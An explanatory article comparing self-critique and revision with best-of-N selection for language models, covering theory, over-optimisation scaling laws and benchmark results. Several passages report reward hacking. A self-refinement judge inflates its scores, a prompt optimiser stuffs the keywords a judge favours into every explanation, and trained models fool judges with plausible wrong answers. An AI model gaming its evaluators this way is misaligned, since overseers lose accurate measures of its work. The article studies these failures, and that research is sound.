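A critic could produce these numbers without giving any useful advice. Suppose it flags 75% of wrong answers and one-sixth of right ones, and the model answers every flagged question afresh. Then $r=0.75\times0.4=0.3$ and $d=\tfrac16\times0.6=0.1$. This critic only selects which answers to keep. The content of a critique matters when it makes the revised answer more likely to be right than a fresh one. If it raised the success rate on flagged wrong answers from 40% to 80%, $r$ would be 0.6 and accuracy would reach 72%.

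### One revision against three independent answers

Writing an answer, a critique and a revision takes three calls to the model, the same number as sampling three independent answers. The chance that at least one of the three samples is correct, called coverage, is $1-0.6^3=0.784$. A selection method's accuracy is coverage times conversion, the rate at which it picks a correct answer when there is one. Selection therefore beats the 54% from revision if its conversion exceeds $0.54/0.784$, or about 69%. Picking one of the three at random is right 40% of the time, a conversion of about 51%.

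Majority voting over three answers cannot win here. It is right 35.2% of the time if the wrong answers all agree, and 49.6% of the time if they never agree and voting breaks ties at random. A reward model might win, but it would have to rank a right answer above a wrong one about 69% of the time, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

The example assumes that every call uses the same amount of compute and that scoring uses none. The token counts for one round of revision showed that the same budget can produce two to six answers, depending on what one counts.

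| Independent answers | Candidate coverage | Conversion needed to beat revision | Conversion of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.0% | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 69% | 51% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 57% | 42% |

It also assumes that the draws are independent and that $p$ is the same for every question, which overstates what sampling can achieve. If the model is instead right 80% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, its average accuracy is still 40%, but three draws include a correct answer for only 49.6% of questions, so no selector can reach 54%. Revision could reach it only by solving some questions that the model never solves without revision.

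Many experiments compare revision with voting, so it matters how much weaker voting is than selection with a good scorer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that voting needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, while best-of-N needs a number proportional to $1/\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most common wrong one, not the change in accuracy above. With a gap of 0.05, voting needs 400 samples and best-of-N needs 20, ignoring constant factors.

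The result assumes that best-of-N has a perfect scorer, so it measures the value of knowing which answer is right, and in many cases understates it. If the right answer has probability 0.35 and its closest rival 0.30, seven draws include the right answer 95% of the time, regardless of the rival's probability. A revision method that beats voting may therefore still do worse than best-of-N with a good reward model.

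### Several rounds of revision

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same accounting to repeated revision of one question. If only the latest answer goes into the prompt, $r$ and $d$ stay the same in every round, and the probability of a right answer converges to

$$\frac{r}{r+d}$$

This is the threshold from before. A question that starts below it improves towards it, and one that starts above it gets worse. Each round closes a fraction $r+d$ of the remaining distance, and in the example this fraction is 40%. If accuracy starts at 40%, it rises to 54%, 62.4%, 67.4% and 70.5% over the first four rounds, and never passes 75%.

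One, two, three and four rounds of revision take a total of three, five, seven and nine calls. To match revision with the same number of independent answers, a selector needs a conversion of 69%, 68%, 69% and 71%, respectively. As the budget grows, coverage approaches 100%, so selection eventually does better than revision if conversion stays above $r/(r+d)$. With an imperfect reward model, conversion may fall as N grows.

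Self-Refine does not fit this model exactly, because it keeps every earlier answer and critique in the prompt, so $r$ and $d$ can change from round to round. They also differ between questions. Early rounds tend to repair the easy cases, so the answers that remain wrong are harder to repair than average.

### Putting scores in the prompt

The accounting takes $r$ and $d$ as given. Other results explain how feedback could make the next answer better than a fresh draw. In the simplest case, the feedback is only a score. Huang, Li and colleagues define self-correction as a loop in which the model receives its earlier answers and a verifier's score for each. They prove that, for any collection of expert transformers (the neural networks behind language models), one wider transformer can learn within a single prompt which expert suits the question.

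In each round, the combined model names an expert, answers as that expert would, and uses the score to choose the next expert. Choosing the expert is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, and good algorithms for it are well known. The gap between the expected reward of the model's last answer and the best possible reward is at most the best expert's gap plus a term that shrinks with more rounds.

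The theorem proves that such a transformer exists, but not that training would produce one. The construction uses only attention layers and a modified position encoding, and its width grows with the number of experts. A static method with access to the same experts could also try each one and keep the highest-scoring answer. The sequential method needs fewer draws only if the scores of a few experts provide information about the others.

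To test the idea, Huang, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task. Each prompt contained a logic puzzle and a string of five letters, all a's and b's. The model had to copy the string if the puzzle had a solution and reverse it otherwise. Without self-correction, accuracy stalled at 63.19%, whatever the size of the model. When the models received the verifier's signal, the larger ones were almost perfect.

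The 63% is close to the 62.5% a model would get by always copying, since half of the test puzzles had solutions and a quarter of random five-letter strings read the same in both directions. The models probably learned to copy because copying was the right response to 90% of their training puzzles. There were only two plausible outputs, so a verdict of "wrong" was enough to identify the right one. An open-ended question has far more possible answers, so ruling one out gives little information about the rest.

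### Keeping only high-scoring answers in the prompt

Earlier answers can help even if the prompt says nothing about their faults. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, model the policy as a mixture of answer styles. If $h$ is the prompt plus any earlier answers, then

$$\pi(y\mid h)=\sum_{\tau} w(\tau\mid h)\,\pi_\tau(y\mid x)$$

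Here $\pi_\tau$ is the distribution of answers in style $\tau$, and $w(\tau\mid h)$ is the model's weight on that style given $h$. The weights follow Bayes' rule, so earlier answers in one style make the next answer more likely to be in that style.

Suppose the email that should propose another date can be written in several styles. A considerate style starts with 10% of the weight and proposes a date in one email out of five, while the other styles never do. A plain draw then includes a date 2% of the time, as before. Suppose also that warm emails are four times as common in the considerate style as in the others. Putting one warm email in the prompt raises the considerate style's weight to 31%, two raise it to 64%, and three raise it to 88%. The chance that the next email includes a date rises to 6%, 13% and 18%, although none of the earlier emails contained one.

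The chance cannot exceed 20%, because every draft still comes from one of the original styles. Yu and colleagues use this limit to derive a lower bound on the number of draws. When a single answer is best, a parallel method needs roughly 1/p draws in the worst case, where p is that answer's probability under the original policy. A sequential method needs at least roughly 1/q draws, where q is the answer's probability under the most favourable style. If p is 2% and q is 20%, these come to 50 and 5 draws. The sequential method can reduce the number of draws by at most a factor of one over the starting weight of the best style, which is ten here.

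Their method, *reward-filtered sequential best-of-N*, tries to approach that limit:

1. Start with only the question in the prompt.
2. Draw an answer and score it with the reward model.
3. If the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$, add the answer to the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until N answers exist, then return the highest-scoring one.

This method chooses its final answer the same way best-of-N does, but the scores also determine which earlier answers the model sees before it writes the next one. A second version adds no answers to the prompt until it has collected a set number of accepted ones.

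Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the second version. The saving depends on how hard the question is and how many draws are needed to collect the accepted answers. For example, the method needs about five accepted answers if the best style starts with 10% of the weight, accepted answers are at least four times as likely under that style as under any other, and the allowed shortfall is 0.01. If one draw in ten passes the filter, collecting five takes about 50 draws.

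The guarantee shows no saving on a question that best-of-N can solve in 50 draws or fewer. If the best answer has probability 1 in 5,000 under the original policy and 1 in 500 under the best style, the guaranteed number of draws falls from about 5,000 to about $500+\sqrt{50\times4{,}500}\approx970$. Both figures omit logarithmic factors, which could cancel out a small saving.

Yu and colleagues also bound the regret of every method that builds its prompts from earlier answers and returns the highest-scoring answer. Earlier answers help only if they make the best answer more likely on average over the N draws. They can also make it less likely, which is the reason for the filter.

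The proofs rest on strong assumptions. They require the policy to be an exact mixture of a finite number of styles, learned from sequences in which every answer to a question is in the same style. Ordinary training text isn't structured this way, although similar models are common in theories of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The proofs also require high-scoring answers to clearly indicate the best style.

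The most important assumption is that the reward model is always right. Yu and colleagues measure regret by the same scores that the method uses, so their analysis excludes the reward errors that can make best-of-N worse at large N. With a flawed reward model, the filter could do more damage than plain selection, because an overrated answer enters the prompt and makes similar answers more likely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call it an inference-time form of reward hacking.

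Yu and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores reasoning steps. The models answered 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and three sets of 30 or 40 mathematics contest problems. Yu and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N and with an unfiltered sequential method, which adds every answer to the prompt. Both sequential methods kept at most the three most recent eligible answers.

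The filtered method was more accurate than best-of-N across the benchmarks and for both models. Its lead persisted or grew with N on MATH500 and one of the contest sets, but the other methods gradually caught up on the remaining three benchmarks as N increased. On MATH500 with 128 answers, the filtered method did best at all five difficulty levels. The unfiltered method did slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easiest levels and substantially better on the two hardest.

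Thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 gave almost the same accuracy on MATH500, while 0.90 and 0.99 were noticeably worse. At 0.97, the filter supplied three earlier answers for 383 of the 500 questions and none for 26, where the method was the same as best-of-N. The claim that filtering helps most on hard questions may therefore not extend to the hardest ones, which may produce no answer that passes the filter. A version that kept the three highest-scoring answers, however low their scores, was less accurate, especially at small N.

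The experiments do not isolate the effect of the shift in style, because the sequential prompts in the main tests also told the model that earlier solutions might contain errors and asked for a short critique before a new solution. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the MATH500 test with the larger model and nearly identical prompts that did not ask for a critique. The filtered method still performed better, so its advantage on that benchmark did not depend on the critique.

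The budget N counts answers but not critiques or the rereading of earlier solutions. Yu and colleagues also stopped all three methods when best-of-N finished, and the filtered method was still ahead in every setting. This makes the result more convincing than matching the number of answers alone would, at least for small models on questions with checkable answers.

### Critiques that locate an error

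A critique can carry much more information than a score. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied a problem with one hidden correct solution of $L$ steps, each with $S$ possibilities, like a combination lock with $L$ dials of $S$ digits. They calculated how the difficulty of the search depends on the feedback after each attempt.

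| Feedback | Order of difficulty | With S = 10 and L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $SL$ | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 6 |
| The complete solution | 1 | 1 |

The *transfer eluder dimension* measures difficulty as the length of the longest series of attempts in which each can still reveal something new about the reward. If the only feedback on a combination lock is "wrong", an attempt eliminates one combination out of a million. If the feedback identifies the first wrong dial, the searcher can keep every dial before it and try another digit on that dial.

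In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to critique-guided revision to justify Critique-GRPO, a way of training models on their own revised answers. They conclude that if the budget is far larger than $SL$ but far smaller than $S^L$, revision will almost certainly find the solution and independent sampling almost certainly won't.

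A trained policy is much better than the uniform guessing this argument assumes. If it gets each of $L$ steps right with probability $s$, independently of the others, independent sampling takes $1/s^L$ draws on average to find a fully correct solution. If a critic always locates the first error, and the model keeps everything before it and redraws the rest, the average is $1+L(1-s)/s$.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps | Average draws, independent | Average draws, first error located |
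|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 64 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 194 | 6.6 |

For a short problem that the policy usually solves, the exponential advantage of guided search almost disappears. If each critique takes as much compute as an answer, guided search needs more calls than independent sampling (2.3 versus 1.9). Locating errors is useful on long solutions, where even a reliable policy is likely to make a mistake somewhere.

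The argument also assumes a critic that finds the first error every time without using any compute. If the critic points to a correct step instead, the model may discard good work. If it misses the first error and points to a later one, the model keeps the mistake and cannot reach the solution. The argument also assumes a single correct solution, but most real problems can be solved in several ways, and a step that is wrong in one solution may be right in another.

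Xu and colleagues allow noisy feedback if it is unbiased, meaning that the true account of the problem fits the feedback at least as well on average as any other. Random mistakes then cancel out over enough attempts. A critic that overlooks the same error every time breaks this condition, and more critiques from it do not help. The condition is especially doubtful for self-critique, because a model that misunderstands a problem when answering it may misunderstand it the same way when checking its answer.

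The position of the first error is a number, so the advantage of knowing it does not depend on written language. A reward model that scores each step could provide the same number, and a program could use it to keep good steps and resample bad ones. But these step-level scorers make errors that generation can amplify. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under its model of those errors, a method that occasionally backtracks by erasing tokens can avoid the amplification.

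Zhang and colleagues also measured what real critiques achieve. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly in all four attempts and asked it to revise its answers. Some critiques said only that the answer was wrong, others also gave the correct final answer, and a third kind, written by GPT-4o, went through the solution step by step.

| Model, after reinforcement learning | Valid step-by-step critiques | Successful revisions, told only "incorrect" | Successful revisions, also given the final answer | Successful revisions, step-by-step critique |
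|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 60.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.1% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 44.7% |

The difference between 2–4% and 11–45% strongly supports the idea that detailed feedback makes a right answer more likely. Both ranges are repair rates, $r$, on questions where independent sampling had already failed four times. Revision had no right answers to make wrong, so $d$ did not affect these results.

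The success rates are still far below the near certainty in the proof, and GPT-4o produced valid critiques for only half to two-thirds of the wrong answers. Its critiques could also suggest the right approach, so the gain may come as much from its knowledge of mathematics as from its ability to locate errors. During training, Zhang and colleagues used only critiques whose verdict matched the answer key and had the critic rewrite the rest, a check that requires known answers.

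## Experiments on over-optimisation by selection and by revision

An experiment on over-optimisation needs two scores for each answer, the one the method is trying to raise and a separate measure of true quality. Because human judgements are expensive, many experiments use a larger reward model or a more thorough set of tests for the second score instead.

### Selecting harder against a reward model

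Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to assess quality. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters and picked the highest-scoring one using one of three reward models or ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Under ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than under the reward models, then fell much faster with further selection. The newest reward models had an advantage in this test because their training data included human judgments of summaries that best-of-N had already picked with an earlier reward model, in a few cases from 512 draws.

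Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model. Summary quality rose, then fell, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the KL formula gives only 6.6 nats for best-of-2048. Yet when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be about equally good.

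In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people to produce the second score, which made it easier to obtain.

1. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the "gold" model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.
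4. They optimised a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit and $\beta$ the damage that builds up, and each method has its own values. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 148 draws, two-thirds of the peak gain would remain at 60,000 draws (10 nats), and it would take about 24 million draws to lose it all. The gain falls slowly as N increases past the peak because KL grows only with the logarithm of N.

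Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

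Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, selection partly rewards lucky noise, so true quality still rises but by less than the scores suggest.

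### What later measurements changed

Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more strongly than the exact formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When they used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had used only for best-of-N.

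Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gain, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. The gain at that N grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

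The fitted curve grows very slowly, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest proxies, this rule could not be distinguished from plain logarithmic growth, but both fitted far better than growth proportional to the amount of data or its square root.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule from a simplified model. If $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most proportional to

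$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For best-of-N, $K$ is roughly $\log N-1$, so the largest N worth using grows at most in proportion to the amount of relevant preference data. This analysis assumes that preference comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared, but a trained reward model generalises to new answers. The bound is more useful for judging how N should grow with the data than for calculating N.

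Developers choosing a reward model for selection usually look at a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on its benchmark and the results of using them for best-of-N on other tasks. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions.

*Cheems* (2025) used human scores to check best-of-32 selection. Annotators scored all 32 answers to each of 87 Chinese instructions, which showed how good an answer each of 26 open reward models would have picked. The paper's human-labelled benchmark predicted these results better than versions of it labelled by GPT-4o, and better than the original RewardBench.

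These correlations help in choosing between reward models, but they do not show how large N can safely be for a given model. For example, Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on preferences between simulated robot movements, then had a planner search for high-scoring movements. The scorers matched 75% to 97% of held-out labels, yet harder search cut the true return by up to 76%. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, best-of-N with N of 16 or more did worse than a single noisy action.

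A robot selects again at every step, so a bad choice can lead it into situations where the scorer is even less reliable. Errors don't compound this way when selecting one finished text. But text has the same problem that Bakshi and Bose diagnosed, which is that accuracy on held-out labels does not predict accuracy on the candidates the search itself produces. They got better results after calibrating the search on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. For a language model, the equivalent would be to check the reward model on answers from the policy it will rank.

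### When tests accept wrong answers

For computer programs, the scorer is often a set of tests, and a system can draw programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when some wrong programs also pass.

Suppose each attempt at a task has probability $a$ of being right and passing, and probability $f$ of being wrong and passing. However many attempts the system makes, the first program to pass is right with probability

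$$\frac{a}{a+f}$$

With $a=0.10$ and $f=0.05$, this is 67%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt beats the weaker one at any budget.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger hidden test sets to judge whether those programs were correct. The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more often its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

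They also counted the harm done by wrong programs. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the calculation did not penalise computation. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

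This happens because programs for easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. In the invented example below, half the tasks are easy. On these, each attempt is right 80% of the time and no wrong program passes. On the hard half, each attempt is right 2% of the time and is wrong but still passes 8% of the time.

| Most attempts allowed | Right programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Points per task, penalty 1 | Points per task, penalty 4 |
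|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 4.0% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 49.9% | 7.6% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 54.1% | 16.4% | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| No limit | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.20 | −1.00 |

Further attempts never lower the share of correct programs, because the system tries again only when no program has passed. Best-of-N with a reward model, by contrast, can replace a good answer with a worse one that scores higher.

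Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why wrong answers that passed the check increased much more slowly for some model families than for others, so the limit of five attempts is not a general rule. The ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes accepts a wrong answer, but not to a proof checker if the formal statement matches what the user meant.

### Selectors that stop improving

Accuracy under selection can also level off without falling. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems from two Llama-3 models. They compared majority voting, best-of-N with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a vote weighted by that reward model's scores. The accuracy of all three methods levelled off at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct candidate kept growing and eventually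 passed 95%. The methods selected a correct answer for a shrinking proportion of those problems, which offset the gain.

Voting must level off because it cannot select correct answers that are rare. A reward model could in principle select them, and this one ranked high on the reasoning section of the original RewardBench. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems by hand and found sound reasoning in more than 90%, including most of those for problems the language model rarely solved. The rare correct solutions were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and a better scorer would have had valid solutions to find.

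### Revised essays rated by people

Revision can over-optimise as well, even though it changes no weights and no program picks the highest score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave a language model 23 college application essays to improve. One instance of the model acted as judge, writing feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another acted as author and rewrote the essay. After five rounds, they compared three sets of ratings:

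- the judge in the loop, which could see earlier versions and feedback;
- the same model as a fresh judge, which saw one essay and no history;
- people with a background in the humanities, three per essay, none of whom saw two versions of the same one.

The judge in the revision loop and the human raters used the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge rated the revised essays much higher than people did, although their ratings of the originals had roughly agreed. People's ratings dropped in the last round while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of ratings kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, people's ratings either stopped rising after the first revision or fell.

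The fresh judge, which was the same model without the history, gave scores close to people's, so the inflation came from the loop. The inflation was worst when the judge and author could both see three earlier rounds. When one could see three rounds and the other only one, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays there could still have been a smaller gap.

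Pan and colleagues suspect that a judge and an author built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people rated its later revisions more highly. Both models are now old. The study shows that self-critique can diverge from human judgement, but it did not include best-of-N, so it does not show whether self-critique diverges more than selection does with the same compute.

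Newer evidence comes from related loops. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that repeatedly revised another model's prompt to get better ratings from an LLM judge. The system detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and instructed the model to open every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that this kind of change raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but left the model's precision at finding defects unchanged.

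Using a different model as judge may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics against a judge that had no answer key. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers, and a strict panel of three families still accepted 55% of them. This experiment changed the model's weights and suppressed its written reasoning, so it optimised against the judge much more strongly than five rounds of editing would. Still, it suggests that judges with different weights can share a weakness for plausible answers.

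### Does distance from the policy explain the risk?

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. Suppose one essay in a million contains a phrase that gets an undeservedly high score from the reward model. Best-of-64 will draw such an essay about 0.006% of the time. If a critique recommends the phrase and half of the revisions adopt it, the phrase becomes 500,000 times as likely. Best-of-N would need at least 500,000 draws to produce the same increase.

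Revision has no comparable limit on how far it can shift the model's answers. Wahi points out that capping the length of a prompt does not usefully cap this shift, since one line can change the answers a great deal. Revised answers may therefore be very different from anything in the reward model's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality to such answers.

However, the limit on best-of-N is weaker protection than it sounds. If the reward model's errors all lie in a range of width $W$, a shift of $K$ nats can change the average error by at most $W\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is already $0.56W$ at N = 4, and at N = 16 it is $0.96W$, almost the full range.

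Staying close to the original policy does not guarantee protection from over-optimisation either. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers, where the original policy has an average true reward of 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates an answer that the policy already gives half the time, and a prompt-like adjustment of limited strength lowers true reward to 0.04. In the other version, the scorer's worst errors are on rare answers. The same kind of adjustment ends at 0.60, while best-of-N peaks at 0.68 and falls towards 0.10 as N approaches 4,096. Either method can do worse than the other, depending on which answers the scorer misjudges.

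The experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion, since policies with the same reward were about equally good even when their distances were very different. Revision has no limit on distance, which is a good reason to test revised answers separately, but this does not show that revision over-optimises more than selection in practice.

The essay experiment suggests that a judge's standards can drift in a revision loop, where it may read its own earlier advice and the author's attempts to follow it. Ordinary best-of-N avoids this problem because the reward model scores each answer without seeing the others. A developer can remove this source of error from a revision loop by having a fresh judge score every version, including the original. That would catch inflated scores, but it would not repair an essay that the critiques had already made worse.

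### Adding a critic to the judge

One counterargument in favour of critiques is that they should make a judge harder to fool. An overseer can check a critique such as "this function fails on an empty list", whereas a score of 1.4 doesn't show where to look.

In 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested this with a simplified form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a weaker model judges. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic and Qwen3.6-35B as judge, on 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). They nested one best-of-N inside another:

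1. Draw 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. Have the judge read each solution with each critique and give the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew $m$ critiques and used the most damaging one.
4. Use that average as the solution's score, and select the best of $n$ solutions.
5. Check whether the selected solution is really correct.

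Setting $m$ to 1 gives an ordinary critic, and raising it optimises the critic more strongly to win. Without any critic, selecting harder against the judge raised the judge's confidence but lowered accuracy on the programming and formal mathematics questions. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critic lowered the judge's confidence and raised accuracy on the programming and mathematics questions.

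Making the critic try harder brought no detectable further benefit. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Solution | Judge alone | With an average critique | With the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Hidden bug | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Without a critique, the judge ranks the buggy solution higher. An average critique is enough to reverse that ranking, and the most damaging critique only widens the resulting gap. Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a small effect, because the estimates became noisier as critic effort increased.

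The team also tested whether the extra text alone explained the gains by giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate was still more accurate on programming and the visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal mathematics. Letting the proposer answer the critique helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on mathematics.

This is fairly good evidence that a critic can make selection harder to game, at least when the judge is weaker than the models it assesses. It is not evidence about revision, because the proposer never rewrote a solution in response to a critique. The sample was small, and the full set of solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per question to generate. The critic also worked without hidden reasoning, so it sometimes listed several false faults before reaching a real one, which led the judge to discount its critiques.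 In some of the tests with a critic, accuracy began to fall at the highest levels of selection, which may mean that even stronger selection would favour solutions that beat the critic too.

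## Comparisons on open-ended tasks

Two experiments from 2025 compared revision with reward-model best-of-N on open-ended requests, such as advice, explanations and help with code. Revision did better in both, but a reward model also chose its final answer, so the experiments compared revision plus selection with selection alone. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the results depend on a judge, usually another language model, which may favour longer answers regardless of quality.

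### How test-time preference optimisation works

Li and colleagues designed test-time preference optimisation (TPO) as an alternative to the "static feedback" of best-of-N. In its standard setting, it works like this:

1. Draw five answers from the policy and score them with a reward model.
2. Show the policy the highest-scoring answer, labelled "chosen", and the lowest-scoring one, labelled "rejected", and ask it to explain the difference.
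3. Ask the policy to turn that critique into instructions for improving the chosen answer.
4. Draw five new answers that follow the instructions, and score them too.
5. Pick the highest and lowest scorers among all the answers so far, and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After the last round, return the highest-scoring answer from any round.

Without any rounds of revision, this is ordinary best-of-5. Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with how training adjusts a model's weights.

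TPO shows the policy which of two answers the reward model scored higher, but not the scores themselves, so the policy has to infer the reason. With the four emails from the earlier example, TPO would compare draft C, which is warm and gives a reason, with the curt draft B. The critique would probably list C's tone as a strength. Neither draft proposes another date, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission, and the policy would have to find it by rereading the request.

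One published example starts from the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen answer described five methods in about 250 words, and the rejected one mentioned two methods in a single sentence. The critique called the rejected answer oversimplified. The instructions then asked for examples, limitations, practical tips and sources. The revised answer kept the five methods almost word for word, added an example to each, and grew to about 425 words. It cited no sources, and it recommended water-efficient appliances, which are of little use to someone looking for water in a desert.

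### Fifteen answers against thirty and sixty

Two rounds of TPO produce 15 answers. Li and colleagues compared the result with best-of-30 and best-of-60 on requests from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. A judge based on GPT-4 chose TPO's answer over best-of-30's in 65.2% of comparisons and over best-of-60's in 57.5%.

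If the ten revised answers had been no different from fresh draws, TPO would have been equivalent to best-of-15. Scored by the reward model, best-of-15 beats best-of-60 only 20% of the time (15/75). GPT-4 ranks answers differently from the reward model, which would move that figure towards 50%. The figure could exceed 50% if best-of-60 had over-optimised, but best-of-60 did better against TPO than best-of-30 did, so there is no sign of that. The revisions therefore probably improved the answers, at least as judged by GPT-4.

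Comparing 15 answers with 60 overstates the compute saved. Each round adds one call for the critique and one for the instructions, so two rounds take 19 calls. The prompts are also longer, because the critique prompt includes earlier answers and each revision prompt includes the best answer and the instructions.

The table estimates the N at which best-of-N sampling would use as much compute as two rounds of TPO. It assumes a question of 100 tokens, first answers of 400, critiques of 250 and instructions of 350. The policy has 70 billion parameters and the reward model has 8 billion, so the reward model needs about a ninth as much arithmetic per token.

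| What one counts | Equivalent N, if revised answers have 400 tokens | Equivalent N, if revised answers have 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 15 | 15 |
| Tokens generated | 18 | 23 |
| Arithmetic, if answers drawn together share one reading of the prompt | 30 | 37 |
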